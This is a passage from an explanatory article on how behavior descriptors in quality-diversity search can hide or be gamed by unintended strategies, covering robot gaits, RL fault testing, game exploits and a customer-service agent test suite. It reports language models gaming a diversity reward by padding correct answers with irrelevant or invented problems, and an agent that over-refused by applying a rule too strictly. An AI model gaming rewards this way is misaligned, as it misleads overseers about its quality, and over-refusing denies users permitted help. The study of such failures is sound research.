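- In Taxi, a car on an 18-by-13 grid collects a passenger and drops them off. The search varied the starting positions and the destination, and a fault was an illegal action or a collision with a wall.

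Fitness was the negative of the policy's reward, so the search favored situations in which the policy did badly. A separate check recorded whether each run counted as a fault. This check partly replaces the expectation that the elbow-walking case depended on. A tester doesn't have to know which cells should be empty, because the check labels the failures, though only those that someone thought to define.

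Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing and with MDPFuzz, a program that repeatedly alters earlier test situations and favors those that lead to unfamiliar sequences of events. They gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated every experiment ten times. The table shows how many more or fewer faults each method found than random testing.

| Task | Descriptor | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
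|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground | up to +206% | up to +152% | about equal |
| Bipedal Walker | Position relative to the goal and angle of the body, averaged over the run | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Taxi | Number of actions to pick up the passenger, then to drop them off | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites beat random testing on all three tasks. Novelty search did even better on the walker, but its results varied a lot between runs, and on Taxi it did worse than random testing. Mazouni and colleagues recommend algorithms that balance novelty with fitness.

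A method can find more faults without finding more kinds of fault, so they also measured variety in two ways. They counted the cells that contained at least one fault, and they measured the average distance from each failed run's final state to its three nearest neighbors. The two measures gave conflicting results in Lunar Lander. MAP-Elites found faults in 189% more cells than random testing, and novelty search in 138% more, but the final states of their failed runs were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing.

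This could happen because the descriptor records the craft's first contact with the ground, and a craft can land safely in the wrong place and then fail while sliding toward the pad. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the policy touched down in many different places and then hit the same edge of the landscape. An engineer repairing the policy might regard all those failures as one fault, but the archive spread them over many cells because they differed at first contact.

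The same descriptor could not have separated two faults that began with the same kind of touchdown. If two craft touched down at the same spot and speed, and one then hit a slope while the other slid out of view, both runs would fall in the same cell, and MAP-Elites would keep only the one with the lower reward. In Bipedal Walker, a trip over a stump and a fall into a pit could produce the same averages. In Taxi, a collision and an illegal drop-off could have the same two counts. These examples follow from the descriptors' definitions; the study doesn't report how often such pairs occurred.

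On Bipedal Walker, the researchers repeated the comparison with three more descriptors, each a different pair of measurements. MAP-Elites found more faults than random testing with all four descriptors, by 11.5% to 30%. Novelty search ranged from about 20% fewer faults than random testing to 90% more. This would be expected if fitness makes MAP-Elites less sensitive to the choice of descriptor, whereas novelty search relies on the descriptor alone. On this task, then, a tester using MAP-Elites could get by with an imperfect descriptor, but one using novelty search could find fewer faults than with random tests.

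There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these gains. The experiments fixed all randomness in the simulations, so they cover only faults that appear under one set of random conditions. MDPFuzz was also a fairly weak baseline, so the advantage over random testing is more informative than the advantage over MDPFuzz. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025), a simpler version of MDPFuzz without its measure of unfamiliar sequences found 175% more faults than the full version on an aircraft collision-avoidance task and 33% more on a driving task, and neither version beat random testing on Lunar Lander. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) found that the crashes from MDPFuzz were mostly similar to one another.

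Later work also complicates the claim of variety. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compared several methods, each generating 10,000 test cases, and found that a quality-diversity method exposed many failures but produced test cases with low diversity. This doesn't contradict Mazouni and colleagues, because the newer study measured how spread out the starting situations were, not the behavior that followed, and two nearly identical starts can lead to quite different landings. A tester who wants faults from across the range of possible situations would need a descriptor that includes the situation itself. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds that different methods found crashes in starting situations that hardly overlapped, so an archive from a single search is unlikely to be complete.

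A tester can avoid designing a descriptor for each task by choosing very general measurements. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this on a set of simple video games. One dimension was the variation in the situations that several policies encountered in the same test, and the other was how confident the policies were in their actions. These measurements apply to almost any game, but it is hard to say in advance what should happen in a cell for moderate variation and high confidence, so a person reading such an archive would be less likely to recognize an oddity from its position.

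#### Ways to beat a goalkeeper

A game studio took the opposite approach and used a descriptor that any hockey player would understand. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) tested the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of Electronic Arts' ice hockey game NHL 26. Human testers spend hours looking for exploits that beat this goalkeeper far too reliably. The studio wanted trained agents to do some of that work and to find several exploits without anyone having to fix the game after each one.

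The RAID method uses a descriptor for the same purpose as novelty search and MAP-Elites, though it is neither. It trains one attacking player at a time against the goalkeeper. The agent uses the same controls as a human player and earns a reward for goals, with smaller rewards for moving the puck closer to the goal and taking promising shots. Once the agent stops improving, RAID records its most common type of shot and its average shooting position over 100 goals. The next agent starts from scratch and gets no reward for a goal scored with the same type of shot from within two meters of that position. If the recorded shot was a backhand, the next agent is still rewarded for scoring with a backhand taken three meters from that position, or with a wrist shot from the same spot.

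Fuchs and colleagues trained 20 agents on fitness alone, with the full reward and no record of earlier strategies, changing only the random starting conditions. Nine ended up with a snapshot from the left and eleven with a backhand from the right. In ten rounds, RAID found both of those strategies and eight more. The researchers showed the results of their first run to the development team, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The agents could still use them because the experiment ran on an outdated version of the game.

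This is stronger evidence than the elbow-walking story that a descriptor can change what people see, because the comparison kept the game, basic reward and learning algorithm the same. However, the six matches show only that RAID could rediscover known exploits, not that it would find ones human testers had missed. The paper doesn't identify the strategies, to avoid helping players cheat. RAID also produced fewer successful agents as it went on. In a 30-round run that took 48 hours, 11 agents failed to reach the minimum scoring rate of 10%, most of them toward the end.

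RAID could not have separated two tricks that used the same type of shot from the same area. Suppose one agent beats the goalkeeper with a fake to the left and another with a fake to the right, and both then take a wrist shot from the same spot. Once the first trick is on the list, the second earns nothing, even though it might exploit a different weakness and need a different repair. The descriptor reflects differences in the approach only when they affect the shot. Two agents shot from almost the same position but skated there from opposite sides, because one used a backhand and the other a snapshot. The descriptor separated them only because their shot types differed.

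The program could also fail to recognize a strategy it had already recorded. One agent learned to shoot from either of two positions, depending on where it started. The program stored the average position, but the agent took about a third of its shots from outside the two-meter circle around that point, so later agents could still earn rewards for copying those shots. Fuchs and colleagues point out that in an extreme case, with the two positions more than four meters apart, most of the shots could lie outside the circle and a later agent could learn exactly the same behavior.

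Some agents surprised the researchers by scoring without taking a shot. The program had recorded strategies only when the agent shot the puck, so these goals caused a bug in the setup. Their definition now uses the puck's last position before the goal in such cases. The original descriptor relied on every goal following a shot, much as the six-legged robot's descriptor relied on a walking robot standing on its feet. Fuchs and colleagues take the episode as further evidence that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them.

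Testers can give RAID a list of strategies before training starts, so that agents ignore tricks the studio already knows about or considers fair play. This resembles the list of unwanted cells that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed for MAP-Elites, except that RAID withholds the reward without preventing the behavior. A person still has to decide whether any other strategy is an exploit or a good way to score. Testers also have to check repairs by trying the original trick again by hand. RAID's two runs found overlapping but different sets of strategies, so if an exploit doesn't reappear after a repair, the second run may simply have missed it.

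## How a descriptor hides a strategy

RAID could not separate two tricks that ended in the same type of shot from the same area. Kistemaker and Whiteson use the term aliasing for cases like this, where different candidates have the same descriptor value, so the search treats them as one. Some aliasing is necessary to keep the search manageable, but they argue that the merged genomes have to be similar. They define similarity by what a genome's descendants can achieve.

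### Which genomes a search can safely merge

Their measure, descendant fitness probability, is the chance that a genome's descendants will have a certain fitness after a given number of generations. Take a genome *x* that reproduces by mutation alone, and let *G*ₙ(*x*, *y*) be the chance that its descendant after *n* generations is the genome *y*. Then

$$G_0(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x=y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad G_n(x,y)=\sum_{z}G_{n-1}(x,z)\,P(z\to y)$$

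where *P*(*z* → *y*) is the chance that a mutation turns *z* into *y*. The sum covers every genome *z* that could have come one generation earlier. Adding up the chances of all genomes with the same fitness *v* gives the descendant fitness probability:

$$D_n(x,v)=\sum_{y\,:\,f(y)=v}G_n(x,y)$$

Kistemaker and Whiteson left out crossover because it would make the result depend on the rest of the population, which changes during a run. Two genomes have the same prospects, in this sense, if they have the same *D*ₙ at every *n* and every *v*. That includes *n* = 0, so the genomes themselves must also have the same fitness.

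Kistemaker and Whiteson illustrate this with 16 genomes laid out in a four-by-four grid. A genome's fitness is 6 minus the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the best genome, in the corner (3, 3). An offspring is equally likely to be a copy of its parent or any adjacent genome. The corners (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have fitness 3. If "adjacent" means sharing an edge, a child of either has fitness 2, 3 or 4 with a chance of one third each, and by symmetry the fitness probabilities also match in later generations. The genomes (0, 0) and (1, 0), however, have different prospects, because a child of the first can't have a fitness above 1, while a child of the second has fitness 2 half the time.

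A descriptor can give any two genomes the same value or different values, and their prospects can be the same or different. That makes four relations:

| Relation | Descriptor values | Prospects | Effect on novelty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Different | Different | Preserves a useful distinction but enlarges the behavior space |
| Overdiscrimination | Different | Same | Wastes trials on two genomes where one would do |
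| Weak aliasing | Same | Same | Saves those trials |
| Strong aliasing | Same | Different | Saves trials if the prospects are close; otherwise the search may neglect the more promising genome |

#### Tests on a grid

To test these ideas, Kistemaker and Whiteson built a task simple enough to compute such chances. A genome consisted of four points on a 100-by-100 grid. All four started at (0, 0), and a mutation could move each by up to three squares in either dimension. A run succeeded when the first point reached (99, 99), regardless of where the other three were. They varied only the descriptor and gave each version 70 runs of up to two million trials.

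Novelty search needed 63,440 trials on average when the descriptor was the position of the first point. Adding the positions of two irrelevant points made 21 of the 70 runs fail, and adding all three made 29 fail. The extra positions made candidates look new even when they were no closer to the goal.

Kistemaker and Whiteson next merged genomes. The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so a point at (20, 70) has the same prospects as one at (70, 20). They folded the grid along that diagonal, giving each such pair one descriptor value, and the average fell to 27,427 trials. Folding it along the other diagonal instead left a behavior space of the same size, but only 6 of the 70 runs reached the goal, because this fold gives the goal the same descriptor value as the start. Candidates close to the goal therefore had descriptor values similar to those the search began with.

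The harm was less clear when the merged genomes differed only moderately. On a smaller grid with a wall that broke the symmetry, folding just the region where the wall made little difference cut the number of trials by more than half. Folding the rest as well raised the average number of trials slightly, but the runs varied too much for the increase to be statistically significant.

#### Tests in mazes

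In mazes, the researchers compared a descriptor that recorded only a robot's final position with one that recorded its position eight times, once every 50 time steps. Fitness depended only on where the robot ended up, so they assumed that robots with similar final positions had similar prospects. Dropping the seven earlier positions should then speed up the search if those positions had been separating robots that ended up close together. To estimate whether they had, the researchers measured how strongly the earlier positions correlated with the last one. A low correlation meant that the shorter descriptor would merge robots the longer one had kept apart.

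Two of the mazes came from Lehman and Stanley. In the medium maze the correlation was fairly low, and the final position alone worked better, as predicted. In the hard maze the correlation was high, and the two descriptors did equally well. But the result in a third, star-shaped maze contradicted the prediction. The correlation there was 0.55, only slightly higher than in the medium maze, yet novelty search needed substantially more trials with the final position alone.

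Kistemaker and Whiteson examined the robots' paths and found that many had become stuck in the star maze's narrow corridors, so a wide range of controllers had nearly identical final positions. They speculated that a robot's whole route might affect what its offspring could do. If so, final position, which seemed the obvious descriptor for a task about reaching a place, grouped together robots whose offspring had different potential. They couldn't rule out that their theory was incomplete instead.

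### Why a harmless merge can hide an exploit

These experiments evaluate a merge by how quickly the search reaches a solution. The underlying test compares only fitness, now and in later generations. Neither formula includes how a candidate achieves its fitness, so by these definitions a good descriptor should merge an exploit with a legitimate solution if their present and future fitness are equal. This is an inference from Kistemaker and Whiteson's definitions, as they don't discuss exploits.

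Suppose that in their folded grid, the points on one side of the diagonal are legitimate solutions and the mirror images are exploits with exactly the same scores. Folding the grid would still save more than half the trials. But the descriptor values would no longer show which side a solution came from, and a person reading the archive would have no reason to check.

An exploit and an honest solution will rarely have exactly the same prospects. The exploit may score higher, or mutations may improve it more easily, and a descriptor designed for efficient search might then separate the two. But it would separate them because of their fitness, and only if the difference was large enough to matter to the search. A designer who wants to see exploits needs a descriptor that separates solutions by method even when their prospects are identical. That is overdiscrimination by Kistemaker and Whiteson's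 definition, and they expect it to slow the search.

### Two gaits in one cell

Aliasing does more harm in MAP-Elites because the algorithm keeps only one solution per cell. If a robot can reach the same destination by several paths, as in an example from *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (2022), an archive indexed by destination keeps only one of them.

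Suppose the six-legged robot walks at 0.30 meters per second with a legitimate gait in which each foot is on the ground half the time. A mutation then produces a gait that exploits the simulator. Its feet tremble against the floor, and the simulator miscalculates the contact forces and pushes the robot forward at 0.45 meters per second. Each trembling foot also touches the ground at half of the checks, so both gaits belong to the cell for 50% contact on all six feet.

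The exploit is faster, so it ends up in the cell whichever gait is found first. When it replaces the legitimate gait, coverage stays the same. Fitness is the distance covered in five seconds, so it rises from 1.5 to 2.25 meters in that cell, and the QD-score rises by 0.75. A person reading the archive sees a good speed in an ordinary cell, unlike the cell that made the elbow-walking gait stand out. The speed of 0.45 meters per second is a little above the 0.40 of the fastest gait in one of Cully's typical archives, but the team was hoping for a higher speed.

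If the exploit moved at only 0.25 meters per second, it would be missing from the finished archive. MAP-Elites would reject it if the legitimate gait was already in the cell, or replace it once that gait appeared. The archive would then hold the gait the designer wanted, but nobody would learn that the simulator had a fault, and another cell might contain a faster gait that used the same fault.

The fault in this example is fictional, but it illustrates a real risk. *E2R* (2022), which describes a method for finding many ways for a robot to grasp an object, warns that favoring diversity in simulation is likely to produce solutions that exploit the simulation's imperfections and don't work in reality.

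#### A recorded score that hid a fall

*Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar case with a one-legged hopping robot. The descriptor was the share of time that the robot's foot touched the ground, divided into 1,024 cells. The best solution from MAP-Elites had an excellent recorded score of 2,648.31, but when the researchers watched it, the robot hopped forward a few steps and fell down.

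The robot may have been lucky, because MAP-Elites judged each solution by a single run and conditions varied between runs. The researchers ran every solution in the final archives ten more times and compared the new average with the recorded score. On the hopper task, MAP-Elites solutions scored an average of 509 points below their recorded scores, compared with 187 and 274 points for two algorithms that the paper introduced.

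Flageat and Cully explain in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) that such solutions accumulate because, once a lucky score is in the archive, a solution that is better on average may never beat it. Luck can also affect the descriptor, so a solution's cell may differ from the one its average behavior belongs to. An observer may then draw a conclusion from the wrong cell. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls archives with this problem "illusory archives".

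Researchers can correct for luck by running the stored solutions again and sorting them into a new archive. Flageat and Cully run each solution 512 times and take the median. This would have exposed the hopper, but it wouldn't remove the trembling gait, because a gait that exploits a simulator fault can work every time.

Storing several solutions per cell might help more. Cully and colleagues noted the possible benefit but kept only one to save computation. Deep-Grid, a variant of MAP-Elites, keeps several, and a new solution can replace any of them, even a fitter one. The honest gait and the trembling gait could then coexist for a while. However, Deep-Grid is designed to handle lucky evaluations, and Flageat and Cully report that it struggles to converge on the best solutions. Someone would also have to watch more than the fastest gait in each cell.

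#### The cost of another axis

The designer could instead add a measurement that separates the two gaits, such as how many times per second each foot lands. Dividing it into five levels would raise the number of cells from 5⁶ = 15,625 to 5⁷ = 78,125. The trembling gait would go to a cell for very frequent landings, where it would no longer compete with the legitimate gait and might look suspicious. But a budget of 20 million trials would average 256 trials per cell instead of 1,280. A designer who knew nothing about the fault would also have little reason to choose this measurement over dozens of others.

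*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes robots that had to coordinate their use of a charging station. A simple descriptor did not distinguish between similar solutions that differed in the robots' speed. A descriptor with four measurements did, but novelty search could explore two of those measurements, the robots' average movement and their distance from the station, without any robots surviving.

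### Other ways to lose a difference

An extra measurement can't restore information that the existing ones discard. Averages over time, for instance, ignore order. A foot has a contact level of 50% if it touches the ground at every other check, or if it stays down for the first half of the run and in the air for the second. The first pattern may come from a steady walk, and the second from a robot that stood still and then fell on its back. Separate averages for each foot also ignore coordination. If each foot of a two-legged runner is down half the time, the descriptor is the same whether the feet alternate or land together.

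A descriptor may also ignore part of the run. Cully's team left out the first few tenths of a second, which helped the elbow-walking gait qualify for a surprising cell, but such a gap can also hide an exploit. If a simulator fault threw a robot forward during that interval and the robot then walked normally, the distance gained would count toward its fitness, but its foot contacts would look like any other walker's. A descriptor based on final position ignores almost the whole run, which may have slowed the search in the star maze.

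Coarse cells merge values that the program did measure. If contact levels round to the nearest of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, a foot that is down 40% of the time and one that is down 60% both count as 50%. Kistemaker and Whiteson tested the effect on novelty search by dividing their grid into square blocks and giving every point in a block the same descriptor value. This never made the search faster, because nearby points had counted as similar anyway, and it made the search much slower once the blocks were wider than the largest mutation. The sharp slowdown came between block widths of 2 and 5 squares for mutations of up to three squares, between 5 and 10 for mutations of up to six, and between 10 and 20 for mutations of up to twelve.

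Every candidate inside a large block looks the same to the search, so it wanders at random until a mutation crosses the edge. An unintended strategy that develops in small steps would face the same obstacle. Until it had changed enough to reach a new cell, novelty search would give it no extra credit, and MAP-Elites would keep it only if it was fitter than the ordinary solution it came from.

The outer limits of the grid can conceal a strategy too. A designer has to choose a range for each measurement, and some programs assign anything beyond the range to the nearest edge cell. Marrero (2024), in *GridArchive*, provides the source code of one such archive. For each dimension, the program calculates a cell number from the descriptor value and then clips it:

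$$\text{cell}=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\left\lfloor \frac{m\,(d-l)}{u-l}\right\rfloor,\;0,\;m-1\right)$$

Here *d* is the descriptor value, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the range, and *m* is the number of cells. (The code also adds a tiny constant to prevent rounding errors.) Suppose the descriptor is distance traveled, with 20 cells for distances from 0 to 2 meters. A robot that walks 1.95 meters belongs in the last cell, cell 19 (counting from 0). If a simulator fault throws another robot 40 meters, the calculation gives cell 400, and clipping changes it to 19, so the two robots compete for the same cell. If fitness rewards distance, the thrown robot takes the cell, and its high score makes the fault easy to notice. If fitness rewards low energy use, the walker may win, and the archive then has no record of the thrown robot. Discarding everything outside the range would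 also hide the thrown robot, unless the program kept a list of what it discarded.

### The robot arm that ran out of alternatives

Aliasing can hide a strategy that people would welcome. Cully and colleagues found an example when they tried their damage-recovery method on an eight-joint robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. The descriptor was the final position of the gripper. MAP-Elites divided a working area of 1.4 by 0.7 meters into 20,000 squares, and each of 15 runs filled more than 11,000 of them. Fitness was higher when the joint angles were similar, so in each square the archive kept the most evenly bent posture found and discarded the more crooked ones.

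The researchers then damaged the physical arm in 14 ways, for example by fixing a joint at 45 degrees, and let it try postures from each of the 15 archives. With 12 types of damage, the arm came within 5 centimeters of the bin's center using every archive, usually in fewer than 11 attempts. With the other two, it succeeded using only 9 and 12 of the archives.

Cully and colleagues explain that the arm needed such different postures after these two kinds of damage that the archives didn't contain them. They mainly blame the descriptor, which they had chosen for its simplicity and which missed some of the important ways the arm can vary. An arm with eight joints can usually reach a point in many postures, but they all have the same descriptor, the gripper's final position. A crooked posture that is useless to an intact arm might be essential to one with a stuck joint, but MAP-Elites would already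 have discarded it.

Results from another method, which searched the joint angles directly without an archive, suggest that better postures existed. In the condition with the 60% success rate, that method's median run ended closer to the bin, although the method reached the target less often. The descriptor was probably not the only cause. It made the postures compete, but the fitness function favored the evenly bent one, and a different function might have kept a more useful posture. Two coordinates were also enough for 12 of the 14 conditions, so leaving out nearly everything about the arm's shape did limited practical harm here.

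### A test suite with no axis for the fault

In the arm experiment, the missing postures became apparent only when the arm failed. Software testers want to find such gaps beforehand. In an August 2026 pilot study for *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, the independent researcher Pulkit Yadav planted defects in a customer-service agent and checked whether an automatically written test suite would detect them.

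The agent was a language model that answered simulated airline customers and used software tools for tasks such as canceling reservations. Another language model read the airline's policy, extracted 30 requirements and invented eight customer personas. It then wrote three scenarios for each requirement: a routine case, an edge case and an "adversarial-benign" case. Yadav treated the 90 scenarios as an archive whose descriptor was the requirement, persona and kind of scenario. MAP-Elites did not evolve the scenarios, and they never competed for cells, so the study is evidence about what a set of axes can reveal but not about selection.

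Yadav introduced seven defects, one at a time. A defect counted as detected if the agent's pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. For five of the defects, the scenarios that involved the altered rule or tool could be listed in advance. If *b* of those scenarios passed before the change and the suite has *N* scenarios, they can lower the overall pass rate by at most *b*/*N*. The table shows that limit beside the measured result.

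| Planted defect | Scenarios involving the altered part | Largest drop they could cause | Measured drop | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the rule on cancellations within 24 hours | 0 of 90 | 0 points | 4 points | No |
| Reversed one condition in the policy | 3 of 90 | 2 points | 0 points | No |
| Removed the tool for canceling reservations | 12 of 90 | 9 points | 8 points | No |
| Told the agent always to transfer customers to a human | 9 of 90 | 10 points | 14 points | Yes |
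| Cut the policy to its first 40% | 51 of 90 | 49 points | 2 points | No |

The suite also missed the remaining two defects, which were a renamed setting in one tool and a shortened conversation history. A separate set of 50 tasks written by hand detected none of the seven defects.

The deleted rule is the clearest example of a blind spot. No scenario tested it, so the suite could not directly show that it was missing. In the handwritten set, 13 tasks involved the rule, and the agent's success on them *rose* by 31 points after the deletion. The original agent had been applying the rule too strictly and refusing too much. This change was also hard to see in the overall average, which rose by only 6 points, possibly by chance.

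With the transfer defect, the agent transferred the customer to a human in 84% of handwritten conversations, up from 36%, but none of the three axes recorded transfers. The generated suite still caught the defect. Only nine scenarios mentioned transfers, but the altered instruction applied to every conversation, so it could cause failures in the other scenarios too.

Yadav repeated part of the study with an online shop, where none of the tasks or scenarios had been identified as testing transfers. By the same calculation, the defect could not lower the pass rate at all. Yet the rate fell by 17 points on 48 handwritten tasks, enough for the defect to count as detected, and by 10 points on 50 generated scenarios, which was not enough. A defect can therefore be visible without having its own cell if it changes behavior widely enough. A tester would still have to read the conversations to learn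 that the agent was transferring too many customers, because no cell represented that behavior.

The measured effect of the transfer defect also depended on the grading method. The defect lowered the pass rate by 20 points when a language model judged the shop's generated conversations, but had no effect when a program checked only the final state of the shop's records, in the scenarios that had such a check. In some scenarios nothing should change, so an agent that hands the customer over without doing anything leaves the records in the same state as one that handles the request properly. Describing a maze robot only by its final position causes the same kind of aliasing.

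Averaging hid another defect that the axes could have located. After Yadav removed the cancellation tool, the pass rate fell by 67 points on the 12 scenarios that needed it, but by only 8 points across all 90. In the handwritten set, the three tasks that needed the tool and had passed before all failed, yet total passes rose from 25 to 27 because of unrelated changes between runs. Looking at individual cells may not reveal a defect either. Cutting the policy affected 51 scenarios, and the pass rate on those fell by 8 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

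These numbers come from one researcher's small study. It had only one example of each kind of defect, the shop version covered just two of them, and most scenarios ran once per version of the agent. The same language model played the agent and the customer and judged the conversations, so it could miss the same problems in all three roles. With a threshold of 15 points instead of 10, the generated airline suite would have detected nothing. Yadav also decided to score each defect's scenarios separately only after seeing the overall results.

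Yadav proposes adding axes based on what the agent does in a conversation, such as calling a certain tool, refusing a request or transferring the customer. The agent's instructions already list most of these actions, so a tester could add the axes without guessing which defect will appear. Yadav has not yet tested whether a suite built this way would detect more.

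## How solutions game the descriptor itself

A solution can earn credit for being different by changing its descriptor value without differing in the way the designer wanted. This is the opposite of aliasing, where two solutions that really differ have the same descriptor value. Selection favors whatever raises the measured difference, and a trivial change may raise it as much as an interesting one. If a search rewarded variety in tool calls, for example, an agent could earn credit by calling a tool and ignoring the result. An axis that records an agent's actions is therefore useful only if those actions mean what the tester takes them to mean.

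### Drifting outward

Novelty search finds useful behaviors once it has exhausted the easy new ones, which happens quickly in a walled maze. Without the walls, a robot can always produce a novel behavior by driving a little farther than any earlier robot.

Suppose earlier robots stopped 10, 20 and 30 meters along a straight line, and *k* is 2. A robot that stops at 25 meters is 5 meters from each of its two nearest neighbors, so its novelty score is 5. A robot that stops at 40 meters is 10 and 20 meters from its two nearest neighbors, so it scores 15. Once that robot is in the archive, the next one can score 15 by stopping at 50 meters, and so on indefinitely. All of these robots count as new under the descriptor, though they only drive farther.

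Kistemaker and Whiteson recount that Lehman and Stanley found novelty search much less reliable when behavior space had no limits. Lehman and Stanley's remedy was minimal criteria novelty search, which gives no credit for novelty to a candidate that fails a minimum standard:

$$\rho_{\text{min}}(x)=\begin{cases}\rho(x) & \text{if } x \text{ meets the standard}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

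If the standard is to stop within 35 meters of the start, the robots at 40 and 50 meters score zero, and the search must find new places closer in. According to Kistemaker and Whiteson, Lehman and Stanley showed that such a standard can speed up novelty search by using the designer's knowledge of the task to shrink the behavior space.

The designer also has to get the standard right. If nothing in the starting population meets it, every candidate scores zero and selection is random. A standard based on a deceptive measure would bring back the problem novelty search was meant to avoid. For instance, requiring robots in Lehman and Stanley's maze to finish close to the goal would exclude those that had started on the long way round.

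#### Standing still in different ways

MAP-Elites usually has a grid with fixed limits, so it can't drift outward forever, but worthless solutions can still fill the grid. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The descriptor was the share of time that each leg touched the ground. In archives from several quality-diversity algorithms, many of the robots were standing almost still and occupied different cells because they held different legs off the ground.

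These robots also benefited from a weakness in the fitness function, which included a bonus for staying upright. The researchers had planned to ignore any solution with less than 10% of the best fitness found on the task, but the bonus alone lifted motionless robots above that threshold, so they raised it to 25% for Ant. This left only 61 solutions in one algorithm's archive of 1,024 cells and none for two other algorithms.

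The filter also removed slow walkers, so the number of discarded robots doesn't show how many were standing still. In the two archives it emptied, even the best robots had less than 25% of the top fitness. Hedayatian and colleagues also had an interest in where the threshold was set, because they were comparing these algorithms with their own method, RePPO, which had the best combined score for quality and diversity on Ant at thresholds of 25% or more. Their observations of the robots are therefore better evidence of gaming than the number removed.

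Applying the filter only after the search had finished gave a more accurate picture of the archives, but by then the motionless robots had already used up trials and produced offspring. Minimal criteria novelty search applies its criteria during selection, when they can still redirect the search.

### Lucky measurements

A solution can also reach an unusual cell by chance. The hopping robot that fell over was in the archive because of a lucky fitness score, but Kistemaker and Whiteson point out that the descriptor can be random too if a task has random elements.

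Even a small chance of error matters when a search runs many trials. If an ordinary solution has a probability *p* of landing in a rare cell by accident, *N* trials produce *Np* false arrivals on average. With a 1% chance per trial, 1,000 trials produce about ten, and the chance of none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Because MAP-Elites keeps only one solution per cell, ten false arrivals can leave up to ten false entries if they land in different cells, but at most one if they all land in the same cell.

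False readings make up the largest share of candidates in rare cells, because few solutions truly belong there. If one candidate in 10,000 really walked without its feet touching the ground, and 1% of ordinary walkers got the same reading by accident, 10,000 candidates would include about one real case and 100 false ones. Replaying a random candidate assigned to that cell would almost certainly show an ordinary walk.

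Fitness can make this worse. Ordinary walkers may well be faster than a robot that moves on its elbows. If a faster one lands in the zero-contact cell by accident, MAP-Elites replaces the elbow walker with it. Coverage stays the same, even though the archive has lost a surprising gait and now holds an ordinary one that only looks surprising.

Selection on single runs can favor erratic behavior in general, even if no individual cell requires it. A robot that stumbles unpredictably has a better chance of landing in many different cells than one that walks the same way every time. If its offspring inherit the stumbling, they have the same advantage. Erratic behavior can therefore be a repeatable way to game the descriptor, unlike a single lucky run.

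Running each candidate several times reduces the number that land in a rare cell by chance. If a solution must land there in two independent runs, the chance of a false arrival falls from 1% to 0.01%, and 1,000 candidates produce an average of 0.1 false arrivals instead of ten. Averaging the descriptor across runs also works. A robot with a foot contact of 0.5 in nine runs and zero in the tenth averages 0.45, which still belongs in the 50% cell of Cully's grid.

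But running each candidate ten times means that 20 million trials cover only two million candidates. Rerunning only the finished archive takes fewer trials. If Cully's typical archive of 12,968 gaits had been noisy, rerunning each gait 512 times, as Flageat and Cully do, would have taken about 6.6 million trials, a third of the original 20 million. Hedayatian and colleagues rerun each robot 256 times before they compare algorithms. Rerunning the archive corrects the final measurements, but it can't recover a genuine solution that a lucky one displaced during the search.

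RePPO reduces the problem during training by keeping a running average of each controller's descriptor. For the walking robots, each round of new results changes that average by only 1%, so one strange run has little effect. RePPO can do this because it trains the same 32 controllers from start to finish, whereas in MAP-Elites every offspring is new and has no earlier measurements to average.

### Padding the answer

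Some of the clearest examples of gaming come from language models trained to give varied answers. In these reinforcement-learning experiments, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Like quality-diversity algorithms, these methods reward both quality and difference, but they aren't versions of MAP-Elites, and most have no cells or archive.

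#### A correct answer followed by another question

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, used an embedding as the descriptor. An embedding is a long list of numbers, produced by a trained model, that places texts with similar meanings close together. To measure the variety in a group of responses, they calculated the determinant of a table of similarities between the embeddings. For two responses with similarity *s*, it is

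$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix}=1-s^{2}$$

Two identical responses have a similarity of 1 and score zero, while two unrelated ones have a similarity of zero and score 1. (The formula used in training adds a stabilizing term and takes a logarithm, but it also rises as positive similarities fall.)

On grade-school math problems, the researchers first combined this score with a reward for a correct final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it correctly worked out that someone had 110 coins, then began a multiple-choice question about the sum of the powers of 5. The added text didn't affect the correctness reward, but it made the response less similar to the others. For example, if added text lowers the similarity of two responses from 0.95 to 0.60, their diversity score rises from about 0.10 to 0.64.

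Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would score lower. The model instead learned to add text that was superficially related to the prompt. When asked how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks took over five days, it gave the right answer, then invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

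The padding stopped once a reward model, a separate model trained to score the quality of a whole response, replaced the check that looked only at the final answer. With this change, the language model solved 76.3% of problems on a single attempt, close to the 76.8% it achieved when trained without the diversity term. With ten attempts per problem, it solved 91.2%, up from 87.9%, so the additional variety included useful alternatives. Chen and colleagues count the need for a reward model as a limitation, since many reasoning tasks rely on a simple check of the answer.

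#### Responses that kept getting longer

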